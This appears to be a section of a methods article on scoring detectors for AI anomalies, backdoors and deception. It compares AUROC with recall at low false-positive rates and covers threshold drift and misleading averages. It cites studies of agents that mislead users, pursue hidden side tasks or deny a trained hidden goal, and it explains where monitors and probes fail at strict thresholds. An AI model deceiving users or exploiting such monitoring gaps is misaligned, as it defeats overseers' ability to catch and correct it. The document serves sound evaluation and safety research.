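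| Detector | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | False-positive rate needed to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping curves | 22% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Hidden anomalies | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Odd normal inputs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5% |

An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand normal inputs should choose the detector that misses hidden anomalies, because the one that flags odd normal inputs would be useless at that rate. But an operator who must catch nearly every anomaly and can check many false alarms should choose the detector that flags odd normal inputs.

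### How rare the anomalies are

When its threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector with overlapping curves catches half of the anomalies. The table gives the expected results for a million inputs.

| Share of anomalies | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 0.6% | 3,000 | 9,940 | 23% |
| 0.001% (ten anomalies) | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

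The AUROC is 0.95 in every row. Suppose ten inputs in a million are anomalous and the threshold flags 1% of normal inputs, which produces about 10,000 false alarms. With overlapping curves, someone would have to check about 2,000 alarms for each anomaly found. The detector with hidden anomalies would catch nine of the ten, and its operator could raise the threshold above every normal score and still catch nine, with no false alarms. With overlapping curves, a threshold strict enough to leave only ten false alarms would usually miss all ten anomalies.

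Experiments tend to resemble the first row. Nearly half of the test images were anomalous in the CIFAR-10 tests by Keenan and colleagues, and the odds of an anomaly are even in ARC's backdoor game. In industry, anomalies are often much rarer. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) list a production-line dataset from Bosch with about 1.2 million examples, of which 0.6% are faulty. They warn that too many false positives can cause "alarm fatigue", in which workers stop trusting the detector.

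### Fixing the false-positive rate

The usual alternative to AUROC is the true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, at a fixed low false-positive rate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue for this measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Their setting is privacy research, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. They object that more than half of a typical AUROC comes from false-positive rates above 50%, which no attacker could use.

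The main example is an attack that guesses an example was in the training data when the model's loss on it is low. On an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test. Among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, where it should be surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that the examples had not been used for training. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified no members. An anomaly detector could fail in the same way if it reliably recognised very ordinary inputs but its highest scores were uninformative.

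An attack can also have an AUROC barely above 0.5 and still be a serious threat to the people it identifies. Carlini and colleagues imagine one that identifies 0.1% of the members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. They recommend reporting recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting recall against the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale so that the low rates are visible.

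Partial AUROC is a compromise that averages recall over a range of low false-positive rates. *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on membership inference, reports partial AUROC because it is more stable than recall at a single rate. For false-positive rates up to 1%, the average recall is about 37% with overlapping curves, 90% with hidden anomalies and zero with odd normal inputs.

### Two monitoring studies that fix the rate

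In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up a mailbox, and looked for cases in which the model misled the user about what it had done. To detect false claims, they replayed the transcripts through a second model and trained a probe on its activations, using labelled examples of deception. Because it relies on these labels, the method is not mechanistic anomaly detection, but it raises the same questions about scoring.

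The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. If its scores formed two overlapping bell curves, it would catch about 71% of deceptive transcripts at a 1% false-positive rate. The test had only 37 deceptive transcripts, and the probe caught 7 of them (18.9%) at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. This pattern is more like that of the detector with odd normal inputs.

The two rates also have different units. Zhang and colleagues set the false-positive rate per turn but counted a deceptive transcript as caught if the probe's score crossed the threshold anywhere in it. Transcripts averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts, and 5% would flag 56%. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower these shares, but the rate per transcript would probably still be well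 above the rate per turn.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with text monitors, which are language models that read an agent's actions and judge how suspicious they are. Some of the agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. On one benchmark, the best probe and the best text monitor had similar AUROCs, 0.987 and 0.977. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, on the agent with the largest gap, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than the main text monitor did.

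Another of their tests used a model they had trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. When the model denied the goal to a free-tier user, the probe's AUROC was 0.75, but at a 2% false-positive rate its recall was also 2%, no better than chance. The low recall may not be an error, because Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not believe it has the goal when it talks to such a user. Either way, the AUROC could suggest that the probe is partly useful, even though it is not useful at the chosen threshold.

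### The case for AUROC

McDermott and colleagues distinguish comparing methods in general from evaluating one for a particular deployment. Before a deployment exists, nobody knows how much harm misses and false alarms will do or where the threshold will be. They argue that there is then no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another. AUROC suits this case because it rises by the same amount whenever a detector corrects the order of two neighbouring inputs, wherever they are in the ranking.

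A common alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. In small samples, one can compute it by finding the precision at each anomaly's place in the ranking and averaging. Suppose a detector ranks two anomalies (A) and four normal inputs (N), with the most suspicious first:

| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
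| N A N N N A | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| A N N N N A (mistake at the top corrected) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| N A N N A N (mistake at the bottom corrected) | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Average precision rewards correcting a ranking error at the top of the list far more than correcting one lower down. That suits an auditor who reads down the list and stops early, but not someone for whom a missed anomaly would be very harmful. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between average precision and AUROC should depend on the intended use, and that the rarity of anomalies is not by itself a reason to abandon AUROC.

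AUROC also uses more of the data than recall at a fixed false-positive rate. With 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, as in Keenan's language-model tests before filtering, AUROC averages over about 98,000 pairs of one clean and one triggered prompt. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on roughly the three highest-scoring clean prompts, so one strange prompt can change the reported recall considerably. AUROC also does not depend on the share of anomalies, so one can compare results from tests with different shares.

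A standard score also makes it harder for researchers to choose one that favours their method. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody should pick a score to make a new method look good, but argue that the application should determine the score, ideally by agreement among researchers. Wheat and colleagues illustrate how much applications differ. If a second inspection catches the faulty products that a detector misses, the manufacturer can concentrate on avoiding false positives, which cause waste. Misses may matter more if products go straight to customers.

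### Thresholds set on trusted data

An operator can use a reported recall at a 1% false-positive rate to predict performance only if they can find the threshold that gives that rate. Researchers can find it using the normal test inputs. In their comparison with text monitors, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on the harmless test steps. An operator usually has only trusted inputs for setting the threshold, and later normal inputs may score differently.

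Suppose scores on the trusted set follow a bell curve, and the operator sets a threshold that flags 5% of them. If later normal inputs score one standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold flags 26% of them. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. A false alarm rate of 1% rises to about 9%, and a rate of 0.1% rises to 1.8%, which is 18 times as many false alarms as planned.

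This problem may not affect AUROC at all. If normal and anomalous scores both rise by one standard deviation, the ranking of the test inputs stays the same, and so does the AUROC. This could easily happen in the quirky-model tests, where all the test prompts are harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues report only AUROC, so we cannot tell from their results how many of Alice's hard prompts a threshold set on her easy ones would flag.

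Keenan and colleagues mention that the threshold could adapt to the scores seen in use. For example, a system could always flag the top 5% of recent inputs, so that the number of alarms stays constant even if all the scores rise. But the system would flag 5% even when nothing was wrong, and if 10% of inputs were anomalous, it would miss at least half of the anomalies.

Small samples also limit how strict a threshold anyone can verify. If a detector flags none of 313 clean prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). So a detector with a perfect AUROC on such a test could raise almost 10,000 false alarms per million clean prompts.

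### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues use the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), a score from 0 to 1 that combines two effects of a defence. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that it classifies correctly. If a defence lowers the first by $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and the second by $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$, then

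$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

Keenan and colleagues count a clean image as misclassified when a detector rejects it. Suppose the attack works on 98% of triggered images and clean accuracy is 93%. Suppose also that a detector rejects 95% of triggered images and 5% of clean ones, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. Attack success falls by 93.1 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4.65 points, so the DER is 0.942. With no false positives it would be 0.966, so a false-positive rate of 5%, or 50,000 false alarms per million clean images, lowers the score by only about 0.02.

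If the attack always worked and the classifier was otherwise always right, the formula would reduce to

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. This is balanced accuracy, which Carlini and colleagues criticise for treating both kinds of error as equally costly. Under these assumptions, a DER of 0.97 could mean that a detector catches 94% of triggered images with no false alarms, or that it catches 99% and rejects 5% of clean images.

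For each detector that outputs a score, Keenan and colleagues use the threshold that gives the highest DER. They wanted to compare detectors with defences that repair the classifier and have no threshold, and to give every method its best chance. Applied to the three invented detectors, this rule gives the following results:

| Detector | Anomalies caught at the best threshold | False-positive rate | DER |
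|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping curves | 88% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Hidden anomalies | 90% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Odd normal inputs | 100% | 5% | 0.975 |

The detector with the highest DER catches no anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate. When the curves overlap, the rule selects a threshold that would raise 120,000 false alarms per million normal inputs.

Finding the best threshold also requires knowing which test images contain the trigger, which a defender would not know in deployment. One could instead set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted images and then calculate the DER. With overlapping curves, the DER is 0.851 if the normal test inputs resemble the trusted ones, and 0.847 if all the test scores rise by one standard deviation. This rise produces five times as many false alarms, but the DER barely changes because the detector also catches more anomalies.

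### Averages over detectors and layers

Johnston and colleagues' results look quite different depending on whether one averages over detectors or takes the best detector for each dataset. On the Sentiment dataset, their online detectors for Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.488, about chance, while the best reached 0.760. Across all ten datasets, the mean AUROC for Mistral is 0.80 when averaging over detectors and 0.93 when taking the best detector on each dataset. An operator could reach 0.93 only by knowing in advance which detector would work best on each dataset.

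The detector with the best overall average can still fail on some tasks. On Mistral, the local outlier factor on probe features had the best online average but scored below chance on Sentiment (0.409) and SciQ (0.457).

Layers add another choice. One can average the AUROCs of the separate layers, combine the layers' scores and then calculate a single AUROC, or report one selected layer. For the Mahalanobis distance on attribution features, applied to Llama on Sentiment, the three summaries differ widely:

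| Summary | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average over layers | 0.441 |
| Scores combined across layers | 0.322 |
| Layer 31 alone | 0.809 |

The layer used in the last row scored between 0.384 and 0.563 on the other four non-arithmetic datasets, so someone who read only that row might wrongly think that the detector worked well.

Picking the best of many layers can also produce a good result by luck. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about anomalies, and a test has 100 normal and 100 anomalous inputs. If chance errors were independent between layers, the best layer would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effect is smaller in practice. Selecting the layer on one set of anomalies and testing on another would remove the effect, but this requires labelled anomalies, which an operator might not have.

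### Averages over tasks

Half of the ten datasets are arithmetic, and detectors did much better on those.

| Model | Five arithmetic datasets | Five other datasets | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

On Llama, the overall average of 0.71 combines near-success on arithmetic with chance performance on everything else. If the collection had one typical arithmetic dataset instead of five, the average would be 0.57. For example, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averages 0.741 on Llama, but it scored at least 0.964 on every arithmetic dataset and at most 0.541 on every other one.

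Röchner and colleagues find the same problem in anomaly detection generally. They invented a deliberately simple detector that counts how many of an input's features are in the top or bottom 5% of the training data. It ranked second among five methods on a widely used collection of benchmarks, ahead of some that use neural networks. Yet it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because none of that point's features is extreme. They recommend grouping benchmarks by kind of anomaly and application, and reporting results for each group.

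Pooling inputs from different tasks before calculating the AUROC can be even more misleading than averaging. Suppose a detector scores every input in one dataset 2 and every input in another 1. Within each dataset its AUROC is 0.5. If the first has 80 anomalous and 20 normal inputs and the second has 20 anomalous and 80 normal, the pooled AUROC is 0.8, because the score depends on which dataset an input came from. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), one score for detecting deception had an AUROC of 0.732 when the model had no instruction to state falsehoods, and 0.793 after pooling with prompts that contained such instructions. The paper warns that the pooled figure partly measures which prompt the model received. Johnston and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating a separate AUROC for each dataset.

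### From scores to stakes

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, so they doubt that such detectors are ready for high-stakes use. The earlier example of filtering training data did not count the good signals lost to false alarms. That loss can be estimated for a detector with an AUROC of 0.76, the best online result for Mistral on Sentiment, if its scores for good and bad signals follow overlapping bell curves. If 500 of 10,000 training signals are bad, a threshold that discards 20% of the good ones would remove about 56% of the bad ones and lower their share from 5% to 2.8%. The developer would lose 1,900 good signals, which may be acceptable.

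If the same detector were used to catch a single catastrophic action and could flag only 1% of normal inputs, it would have about a 9% chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 99% would require flagging about 91% of normal inputs.

High-stakes use also depends on how well the detector does on the task where the anomaly occurs, and a good average is weak evidence of that. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.365 on SciQ with Llama. Used as the same kind of filter, it would discard 20% of the good signals but only about 9% of the bad ones, so the share of bad signals would rise slightly, from 5% to 5.6%. A developer who checked a sample of the discarded signals could notice this and stop, but in high-stakes use the failure might not be noticed until a catastrophe occurred.

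The detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that two models are too few to establish a trend. They add that real tasks will differ systematically from their artificial ones and that performance could fall to chance. They say that benchmarks much closer to the intended task are needed to find out whether detection would work in a real case.
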